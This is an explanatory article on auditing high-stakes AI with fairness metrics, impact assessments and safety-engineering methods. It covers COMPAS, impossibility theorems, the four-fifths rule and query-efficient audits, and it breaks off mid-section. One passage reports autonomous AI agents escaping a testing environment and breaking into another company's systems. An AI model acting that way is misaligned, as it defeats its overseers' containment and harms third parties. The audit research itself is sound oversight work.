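# Fairness metrics and impact assessment as tools for auditing high-stakes AI systems

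## What an audit of a high-stakes AI system looks for

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination against stated criteria. It may be done by the company that built the system, the organisation that uses it, or an outsider. Auditing is much older than AI. American carmakers, for instance, publish the fuel economy of their vehicles, and the Environmental Protection Agency checks the figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses this comparison to explain what audits could do for AI.

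An auditor may check that a system obeys the law, meets an industry standard or does what its seller claims. When a system affects people's health, liberty, work or income, auditors also look for harm, mainly with two tools. Fairness metrics are numerical comparisons of how a system treats or performs for different groups of people. Impact assessments are documented processes for working out whom a system may affect, how, and what to do about it. Some researchers have borrowed a third approach from safety engineering, the field that works to prevent accidents in aircraft and nuclear plants.

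### What makes a system high-stakes

A system is high-stakes when its mistakes can seriously harm people. Examples include medical risk scores, such as a model that estimates which preterm infants are about to develop sepsis, hiring filters that narrow down the applicants a recruiter sees, and police face recognition, which proposes a name for a face in a photograph. McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that a woman spent six months in jail after a false face recognition match.

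The European Union's legal test for a high-stakes AI system is its intended purpose. *Annex III* of the AI Act covers systems intended for particular uses in eight areas, including recruitment, emergency patient triage, public benefits and the remote identification of people by their faces. The US government judges its own agencies' uses of AI by the part an output plays in a decision. A use is "high-impact" if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health or access to employment.

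*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) applies the American test for high-impact AI to hiring. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. In Kupor's view, a tool that screens résumés is generally not high-impact if an official reads the application itself and decides on that basis. The same tool is high-impact if officials in practice accept its output without scrutiny, so nobody can judge the stakes from the software alone.

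### Who audits, and what they can see

The developer has full access to the training data, the code and the finished model, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models that later proved central to its product plans.

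The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, an employer or a police force. It holds the records of what happened to people, but it often cannot examine the internal workings of a product it has bought. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the agency's hiring service and found that the agency had no access to the platform's matching and ranking logic, or to the results of any fairness tests the vendor might have run.

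A contracted auditor, or any other investigator a company invites in, sees only what the terms allow, and those terms can be restrictive even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

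Regulators can have the legal power to demand more. Europe's data protection authorities, for example, have broad authority to run compliance tests. But regulators tend to lack staff and expertise. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assessed medical devices that use AI.

Journalists and academics can mostly only send a system inputs and observe its outputs, as any user can. This is called black-box access, and it has been enough for some of the field's best-known findings. The US standards institute NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular test of face recognition software until an outside audit called Gender Shades. For years it therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. *Addressing the regulatory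 gap* (2024) cites further examples, outside audits of discrimination in online advertising and of YouTube's recommendations, both done with limited access.

The labels for auditors are used somewhat inconsistently. By convention, a first-party audit is a company's audit of its own product, a second-party audit is done by a contractual partner or its agent, and a third-party audit is independent. But Cen and Alur count a consultant paid by the developer as "external", while Raji and colleagues note that the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight. Raji and colleagues also observe that convention does not treat investigations by journalists and academics as audits, though Cen and Alur do count them. When judging an audit, it is more useful to know who paid for it, who chose the questions and who could stop publication than to know its label.

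Cen and Alur distinguish between access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the trained model. They argue that an auditor needs at least to be able to query the trained model, because the same data, procedure or architecture can produce many models that behave differently. They compare this black-box access to being able to crash-test a car, and access to the model's internal parameters to being able to inspect every piece of the car as well.

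Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor measure the gap between its average predictions for two groups. They used 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and trained a second neural network to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. They varied the size of this network and how much of the classifier's internals it could see. More queries and a larger network helped more than access to the internals. In another experiment, where the auditor had to spot a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive. An outsider with enough queries can apparently measure a gap between groups quite well, provided that the company reports the model's responses honestly. However, the classifiers in the fairness experiment had only five inputs each and used synthetic data, so the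 finding may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool.

### The part and the whole

Even complete access to a model does not show what people do with its output. The data, the model and its outputs are components of a system that also includes the people who use them and the institutions they work in.

To evaluate face recognition software on its own, an auditor measures how often it proposes the wrong face. To evaluate its effect in use, the auditor has to ask who looks at the proposed face next, what other evidence they must find before they arrest anyone, and whether they actually look for it. In a Kentucky face recognition case, police arrested a man for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, department policy allowed officers to treat a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge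 let his suit against the detective proceed, ruling that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same failure in Florida, where police treated candidate matches as probable cause.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. More accurate software would make such arrests rarer, but the check that should catch its remaining errors would still be missing.

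In the Barcelona audit, Galdón-Clavell followed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings through seven stages, from the employer's request to the handover of a shortlist. Overall, men and women fared the same, within statistical error. But for mid-salary jobs, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the rate of the best-placed group, just under the 80% threshold that practitioners commonly treat as a warning.

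No candidates in the pipeline were aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the candidate pool with official labour statistics. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed it, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. The records held nothing on candidates' skills or experience, so the audit cannot show how much of the difference between men and women reflects qualifications.

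Other industries learned through failures to examine whole systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software and put it into service without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. The crashes happened even though aviation has audited how parts work together since the 1960s. AI has much less auditing of this kind. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and others, which found that over 57% of measures for evaluating responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

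### Five kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines a harm as an adverse lived experience that results from a system's operation in the world. The paper reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms in them into five kinds.

| Kind of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from people in disadvantaged groups | A recruitment tool ranks men's résumés above those of other applicants |
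| Representational | A system's inputs or outputs reinforce a group's low standing | Searches for names common among Black Americans bring up more advertisements with the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
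| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people, or someone's agency, well-being or privacy | A woman whose former partner keeps turning up where she is discovers that a second person has connected to her car through its app |
| Social system | Damage builds up across society: in public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts spread propaganda and create an illusion of mass agreement |

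The categories overlap. Shelby and colleagues place wrongful arrest among political and civic harms, a branch of social-system harm, but the same arrest might begin as a quality-of-service failure if the software is worse at telling apart the faces of one group. Some of the five categories are also harder to count than others. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) repeats the researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between allocative harms, which are immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harms, which are slow, diffuse and hard to formalise. An auditor who counts only what is easy to count will mostly find allocative and quality-of-service harms. The list also has gaps, since it comes mainly from academic papers with a Western outlook, and Shelby and colleagues warn that a taxonomy can draw attention away from harms it leaves out.

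### Three approaches

To calculate fairness metrics, an auditor needs a record of each person's group and of what the system predicted or recommended. Comparing errors also requires a record of what turned out to be true. The results are numbers for each group, such as the share of people whom the system wrongly flagged. A data scientist inside or outside the company can calculate them alone if the records exist. The records are often incomplete. For example, 24% of the Barcelona records had no entry for gender.

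An impact assessment is a document that sets out a system's likely effects and the planned remedies, based on questions about what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The people who build or run the system usually write it. At the audio-streaming company that Ashar and colleagues studied, product teams completed 107 assessments from a template of more than two dozen questions. The company used them to find where a deeper technical examination was necessary, and did not intend them as full audits of code or model outputs. Raji and colleagues similarly distinguish an audit in the strict sense, which compares a product with clearly stated expectations, from an impact assessment, which is more open-ended. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends also consulting affected communities and domain experts about who could be harmed and how.

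System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering. It starts from losses, meaning outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept. (The term is unrelated to the "loss function" that engineers minimise when they train a model.) Analysts diagram who or what controls each process, then work backward from each loss to the decisions that could cause it, whether a machine, a nurse or a manager makes them. This produces a list of safety requirements. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried the method on three AI systems, including a sepsis model for preterm infants under development in the Netherlands. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Rismani and colleagues wrote a guideline meant to let people without safety training use it.

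People who favour different approaches disagree on four questions. The first is whether measurements of a model track the harm that people suffer. The second is whether an analyst can treat a social harm, such as a demeaning stereotype, as a loss in the way that a plane crash is a loss. The third is which approach tells engineers what to change, and not merely that something is wrong. The fourth is what happens to these tools when the law requires them and companies have a reason to do the minimum. A poor audit can then be worse than none because it lends credibility to a faulty system, a danger that *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) discusses as "audit washing".

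## The case for measuring data and errors group by group

Once the records exist, a fairness metric takes little work to calculate. The auditor only has to count people and divide, and free software can do the counting. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) report in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* that dozens of such tools exist.

The results are also repeatable. Auditors who apply the same formula to the same records get the same number, whereas two teams assessing the impact of the same product may well list different harms. An employer can therefore compare this year's model with last year's, or one vendor's product with another's. If the owner releases the records, an outsider can check a published figure by recalculating it.

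### Checking the data

An auditor can start with the training data, before the model makes any predictions. The simplest check is group representation, which means comparing each group's share of the training data with its share of the population the system will serve, usually taken from official statistics. A shortfall may explain why the model later makes more mistakes about a group, since it had few examples to learn from. It can also reveal that some people in the group never applied.

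Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company with a reputation for not hiring women. Only very strong female candidates apply, and the company, aware of its reputation, accepts men and women at equal rates. A model trained on these decisions sets a higher bar for women, yet its selection rates look equal. The comparison with the wider population signals a problem, as it did for the missing over-55s in Barcelona. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also recommend comparing the training data with records from live use. One way is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the model is being used on a different population from the one it was trained on.

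The auditor next checks label balance by comparing how often each group has the favourable label. A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. In the Adult dataset, a set of 1994 US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods, the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of men with the favourable label is 19 percentage points higher than the share of women. A model trained on these records will probably reproduce much of the gap. The comparison does not show whether the gap comes from discrimination, from different jobs and hours, or from who ended up in the sample.

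Label quality is harder to check. Labels can be wrong, or they can accurately record the wrong thing. An arrest, for example, is a proxy for a crime, a measurable substitute for what matters. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. An auditor can check whether the difference between groups is smaller in a second source, such as surveys of crime victims. If people assigned the labels by hand, the auditor can have several of them relabel the same records and see whether they disagree more about some groups. These checks take time and money, but the error rates in the rest of an audit depend on the labels, and a model that perfectly reproduces biased labels will appear to make no errors.

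To check for missing data, the auditor counts the blanks in each field for each group. Filling blanks with the average value, a common repair, makes the members of a poorly recorded group look more alike than they are. Blanks can also be informative, since a patient with no test results may be healthy or may have no doctor. When the blanks are in the group field itself, as with gender in Barcelona, every comparison between groups leaves people out. The auditor can at least check whether those people fared differently from the rest.

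Finally, the auditor looks for features that stand in for a protected trait (fairness researchers also call these proxies). Deleting gender from the data achieves little if occupation and marital status reveal it. To check, the auditor tries to predict the trait from the remaining features. Galdon Clavell and colleagues did this with high accuracy on the Adult data. They also found that gender added little to the income predictions, because other features already contained the same information.

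This check shows that a model could use stand-in features, though not that it does. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further by using Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. A second classifier then predicts a person's group from these contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the model reaches its decisions differently for different groups. This test can catch a model that favours women through one feature and penalises them through another, so that the two effects cancel out in the selection rates. It is strict, however, because groups that really differ in, say, years of experience will also have different contributions.

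### Counting errors

An auditor compares a model's errors by sorting people into the four cells of a confusion matrix, according to what the model predicted and what happened. Suppose a score flags defendants as likely to be arrested again within two years and produces these invented results for two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (true positive) | 300 | 120 |
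| Flagged, no new arrest (false positive) | 75 | 30 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (false negative) | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (true negative) | 425 | 770 |

The base rate, the share of people who truly have the outcome, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Every common group metric is a ratio of cells in this table, and most well-known fairness criteria require one or two of those ratios to be equal across groups.

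| Metric | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged people ÷ everyone | 37.5% | 15% | Demographic parity, also called statistical parity |
| True positive rate | True positives ÷ everyone with the outcome | 60% | 60% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ everyone without the outcome | 15% | 3.75% | Equalized odds, together with the true positive rate |
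| Positive predictive value | True positives ÷ everyone flagged | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity |

The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, which comes to 40% in both groups. The invented score therefore satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity and equalized odds.

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Auditors check these systems for calibration, which means that among people with the same score, the same share of each group should have the outcome. If the score is meant as a probability, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should have the outcome.

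An auditor can also make any of these comparisons within narrower groups. A bank might refuse more applicants from one group only because its applicants have lower incomes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe a conditional version of demographic parity, which compares people of similar financial means and averages the differences. Ferrara proposes a related test for rankings whose formula is secret. It removes the part of the ranking that job-relevant features can explain, then tests whether the rest still varies with the protected trait. Someone has to decide which features are relevant, and if the list includes a stand-in for gender, the test will miss discrimination.

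### The four-fifths rule

In hiring, selection is the benefit at stake, so auditors usually compare selection rates first. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 100 of 200 men and 38 of 100 women pass a résumé filter, the rates are 50% and 38%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.76. The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If two more women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.8.

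US agencies set out the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if very few people applied. A low ratio does not settle a legal case, because an employer can defend a test by showing that it measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that whether a test measures what the job requires is as relevant a question for machine-scored résumés as it was for older tests. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination.

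The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. In its announcement, the department argued that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because unequal results could make them liable regardless of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the White House has been sent, for review, the commission's proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines.

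Congress has not changed the Act itself. As the National Law Review points out, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its ban on practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact. Without the guidelines, an auditor could still calculate the impact ratio, but the 0.8 threshold would lose its federal backing.

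The impact ratio can miss how few candidates come from one group. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates has a perfect score. The representation check would catch the shortage of women, which is a reason to run the data checks and the error comparisons together.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over fairness metrics began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score made by Northpointe. Courts in several US states used the score to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years.

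Among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The opposite error favoured white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had compared the wrong rates. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and by that measure the score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Both calculations were correct. ProPublica's showed that COMPAS failed equalized odds, and Northpointe's showed that it came close to predictive parity.

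Other researchers could check ProPublica's analysis because it had published its data and code. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had misapplied its own two-year cut-off and kept too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. The mistake distorted the positive predictive values but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stood. It would be hard to correct a written description of a system's likely harms so precisely.

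### Why the criteria conflict

Within months of the dispute, researchers proved that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Alexandra Chouldechova's proof, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, uses only the cells of the confusion matrix.

Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of n people, pn have the outcome, and the system catches (1−FNR) × pn of them. These are the true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1−PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1−p)n people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

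FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The invented score above has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups. For group A, with a base rate of 50%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. For group B, with a base rate of 20%, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3.75%. People in group A who will not have a new arrest are therefore four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B, even though the score has the same PPV and FNR in both groups.

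A developer who wants equal false positive rates has to accept a higher FNR or a lower PPV in one of the groups. Lowering group A's rate to 3.75% with the same PPV would mean missing 85% of the people in that group who will have a new arrest. Raising group B's rate to 15% with the same FNR would mean lowering its PPV to 50%, so half of the flags in that group would be wrong.

The formula also helps interpret the COMPAS figures. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. A score with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.38 for both groups would have had false positive rates of about 44% and 27%. The actual gap was wider, at 45% against 23%, but the difference in base rates alone would have produced most of it. The score could still be biased, because the base rates count arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime.

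Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a score is calibrated as a probability, so the average score in each group equals the group's base rate, p. Suppose also that people with the outcome have the same average score, x, in every group, and people without it have the same average score, y. Then px + (1−p)y = p, which rearranges to p/(1−p) = y/(1−x). The right-hand side is the same for every group, so the base rates must be equal too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

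Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates will differ unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the model is no better than guessing.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares two similar neural networks on the Adult data. The first, an ordinary network, selected men and women at rates that differed by 17 percentage points, and its true positive rates differed by 7.5 points. The second was trained to equalise selection rates. Its gap in selection rates was less than half a point, but its gap in true positive rates was 32 points.

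The formula describes decisions and outcomes, so it also holds for a judge or a loan officer who sorts people into two categories. Sceptics may distrust fairness metrics because of the conflict, but it would exist without them, and nobody would see who was harmed by it.

The metrics also make explicit a choice about which errors matter most. When a flag leads to a punishment, such as detention, the people wrongly flagged are harmed most, so there is a good case for comparing false positive rates across groups. When it leads to help, such as extra medical care, the people the system misses lose most, and false negative rates matter more.

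### Small groups

All of these rates come from samples, and a small sample can produce a large gap by chance. Suppose a hiring filter selects 400 of 1,000 applicants (40%) and 12 of the 40 applicants from a small subgroup (30%). The impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is the square root of (0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.4 × 0.6/1,000), or about 7.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 24.5 points against the subgroup to 4.5 points in its favour. The data are therefore consistent with both serious discrimination and none. If the subgroup had 400 applicants and the filter selected 120 of them, the rates would be the same, but the interval would run from about 15 to 5 points against the subgroup, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

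In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose replacing fixed thresholds with tests that adjust to the size of the group. If the subgroup and everyone else each include at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people, they use an interval like the one above. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which first assumes that all combinations of rates are equally likely and then updates this assumption with the observed counts. They draw many possible pairs of rates from the result, calculate the difference within each pair, and report the range that contains 95% of the differences.

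They also calculated how small a group can be before auditing it becomes pointless. When a system rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9 people in a group of 10 for the test to detect a disadvantage at the usual 5% significance level. When it rejects 90% of all applicants, the test can detect a disadvantage only in groups of at least 35 people, even if the system rejects every member. This matters most for intersectional groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority, who may face particular disadvantages and often have few members in the data.

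An audit may find no statistically significant disparity for a small group only because it has too few records to detect one. The auditor may need to add records, perhaps from several years or employers. Testing many subgroups, however, raises the risk of false alarms. At the 5% level, an auditor who tests 40 groups should expect about two false alarms even if the system treats everyone alike.

### Auditing through a limited number of queries

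An auditor with only black-box access spends money or time on each query, and companies may limit the number of queries. Two methods from 2026 reduce the number needed.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points. Pitsiorlas and colleagues send test cases one at a time. After each answer, they find the pair of rates with a gap above 5 points that best fits the results so far, and the best-fitting pair with a gap of 5 points or less. They report a violation once the first pair fits 16 times better than the second, and compliance once the second fits nearly five times better than the first. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

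The method needed far more queries when the model was closer to the limit. On the Adult data, where selection rates differed by 17 points, it found the violation in all 20 runs, after 191 queries on average. On newer census data from California, where the gap was 9 points, it took 2,349 queries on average, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive.

Equal opportunity was harder to audit because only people who actually have the outcome can be used as test cases. The two ordinary networks trained on the Adult data had gaps of about 8 points in their true positive rates, and 70% to 80% of the runs ended without a verdict. But the method rarely gave a wrong verdict, and an audit that used every available case judged these two models correctly each time. A regulator who sets a strict limit therefore has to give auditors enough queries to enforce it.

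More access helped in some cases. When the auditor could see the raw numbers behind each decision, the average number of queries for the California model fell from 2,349 to 708. But the auditor was then comparing the groups' average raw numbers, which can differ even when the decisions do not. When the auditor tested for equal opportunity on the same data, seeing the raw numbers made the audit less conclusive.

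Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries an audit needs by choosing them carefully. They measure how well a language model ranks cases by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The fairness metric is the difference in this chance between two groups. The auditor trains two small models to imitate the answers received so far, one with as large a gap between the groups as those answers allow and the other with as small a gap. The true gap should lie between these two. The auditor then queries the language model on the cases where the two small models disagree most, which narrows the range.

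They first tried this on a detector of hateful comments that they had deliberately made worse for marginalised groups. Their method took 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while random sampling balanced between groups took 5,956. The advantage was smaller for a looser target of 0.05, where their method took 80 queries and random sampling took 452.

The second test asked a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to identify people's professions from their biographies. The method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 for the strict target, and 148 instead of 212 for the loose one. So the largest savings came from a system with a severe, planted bias. Even for that system, the figure for random sampling is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1,300 to 7,700 queries.

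Both methods need test cases whose group the auditor knows, and to measure anything beyond selection rates, the auditor must also know the right answer for each case. People can judge whether a comment is hateful by reading it, but nobody knows how well the applicants rejected in hiring would have done the job.

### When two tools disagree about one dataset

Measurements are repeatable only if everyone calculates the same metric. To compare popular tools, Galdon Clavell and colleagues trained decision trees on the Adult data and ran the predictions through each tool. Galdon Clavell and Aumaitre work for the auditing firm Eticas.ai, and the paper promotes the firm's method, but the results are still informative.

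IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, gave conflicting results on ethnicity. It classed the difference between the selection rates of white and non-white people, 7.2 percentage points, as no bias, but classed the ratio of those rates, 1.56, as bias. These figures imply that the model predicted a high income for about 20% of white people and 12.8% of non-white people. The difference looks small because both rates are low. Another toolkit, Aequitas, gave the ratio as 0.64, which is the same result with the rates divided in the opposite order.

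Researchers also sometimes confuse ratios with differences. Ferrara and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between two rates. Rates of 20% and 12.8% would easily meet that limit, but they would fail the actual rule, which uses their ratio.

The two tools also gave different results on errors. AI Fairness 360 reported no bias between women and others on its two error metrics, which measure differences and came to about 5 and 6 points. Aequitas reported a failure because the false positive rate for women was a third of the rate for others. Both measurements can be correct, since false positive rates of 3% and 9%, for instance, differ by a factor of three but by only 6 points.

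The paper also calculates the impact ratio that New York City's bias-audit law requires. For ethnicity in the training data, it reports 0.369, but the results from both toolkits imply 0.64. This further disagreement is probably just a slip, and readers can spot it because the paper prints all three figures.

Most of these contradictions would disappear if auditors named the metric, the threshold and the form of comparison before they looked at the results. Otherwise a company can run several tools and publish only the most flattering result.

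Galdon Clavell and colleagues go further, arguing that metrics of a model's output mean little without information about its data and surroundings. They disqualify the Adult training data altogether, partly because it over-represents white people and men. They compared records from 1994 with the 2020 census, so some of the mismatch reflects changes in the US population over that period. They consider this irrelevant to their argument, but an auditor of a real system should use reference figures from the right year. Their other reasons, the unequal labels and the features that reveal gender, also rest on group-by-group measurements and do not depend on the census year.

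### Who chooses the metric

If no system can satisfy every fairness criterion, whoever picks the metric has a great deal of power. That person is usually an expert or a regulator. Supporters of metrics can reply that the people a system judges could help choose the metric, and a recent experiment suggests that they are able to do so.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 people with no training in AI for sessions of about an hour and a half and showed them a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard metrics and, using custom software, helped each person turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check.

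The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a standard metric unchanged, though mostly for traits that the law does not protect. One participant, for example, wanted unskilled workers who were good credit risks to have the same chance of approval as other good credit risks. This criterion applies the equal opportunity metric to a group that an expert would probably not have examined. Eight criteria combined several standard metrics, and six were new formulas for comparing outcomes. The remaining 18 concerned how the model worked. One of these required the model to give credit history the most weight and gender and age none.

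So the standard list covers only part of what people mean by fairness, but much of the rest can also be measured. The study was small, and its participants were recruited through a university and had an average age of 31. They had seen the eight standard metrics before writing their own criteria, which may have influenced what they wrote.

Some of their choices would not have achieved what they wanted. Ten of their criteria only excluded certain features, such as gender, from the training data. This would change little on the Adult data, where other features reveal a person's gender, and it could make the result harder to check if the company then stopped recording gender. Everyone who combined metrics required all of them to hold at once, which is mathematically impossible for some combinations when base rates differ. People who help choose a metric therefore need to see the trade-offs in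 figures, such as how many more creditworthy applicants the bank would refuse under each option.

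## The case for assessing social impact

A fairness metric can show that a system treats two groups differently, but not whether anyone should build the system. A pilot project in San José, California, used street images to train software to recognise potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people might be living in. If the software made no errors, an auditor comparing error rates would find nothing wrong, yet homeless residents could reasonably fear what the city would do with a map of where they slept. According to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the city's digital privacy office was already working with the research institute on an assessment process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and help decide its scope.

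Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* uses the term "specification dilemma" for the problem that a system can harm people both by failing to work as specified and by working exactly as specified. Face recognition that misidentifies people leads to wrongful arrests. But even without errors, it can discourage people from joining a protest or help a stalker identify a stranger in the street, and an error rate would not measure either of these harms.

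Supporters also argue that an impact assessment can start earlier than an audit based on fairness metrics. It needs only a description of the planned system, so it can begin while the plan is still easy to change or drop. An auditor cannot calculate a false positive rate, for example, until there is a model and a record of what happened to people.

An impact assessment is also supposed to pair each likely harm with a remedy and a person responsible for it, whereas a false positive rate of 15% describes a system without making anyone responsible for acting on it. Data & Society attribute much of the interest in impact assessments to this pairing. Impact assessments also spare lawmakers from having to understand every algorithm, since they can require the organisation that wants to use one to find out what it does and answer for the result.

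### Where the procedure comes from

US federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements since 1970. Before a major project such as a dam or a highway, the agency must describe the likely effects and compare alternatives, including not going ahead. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law requires agencies to make an informed decision but not to choose the least harmful option. But opponents can sue over a careless statement, and a judge can halt the project until the agency corrects it.

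The idea later became part of privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the risk stays high despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can forbid the project.

Human-rights assessment changed whose risks companies consider. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for harm to other people as well as danger to the business. The principles define a harm's severity by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right.

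Data & Society compared assessments in these and other fields and found ten components common to all. These include an event that triggers the assessment, a method, public consultation, a body the assessed organisation must answer to, and some form of redress. Data & Society concluded that no existing process for algorithms dealt adequately with all ten.

### The steps of an assessment

A government department might want a model to flag disability-benefit claims that may involve overpayment. An officer would review each flagged claim and decide whether to suspend payments.

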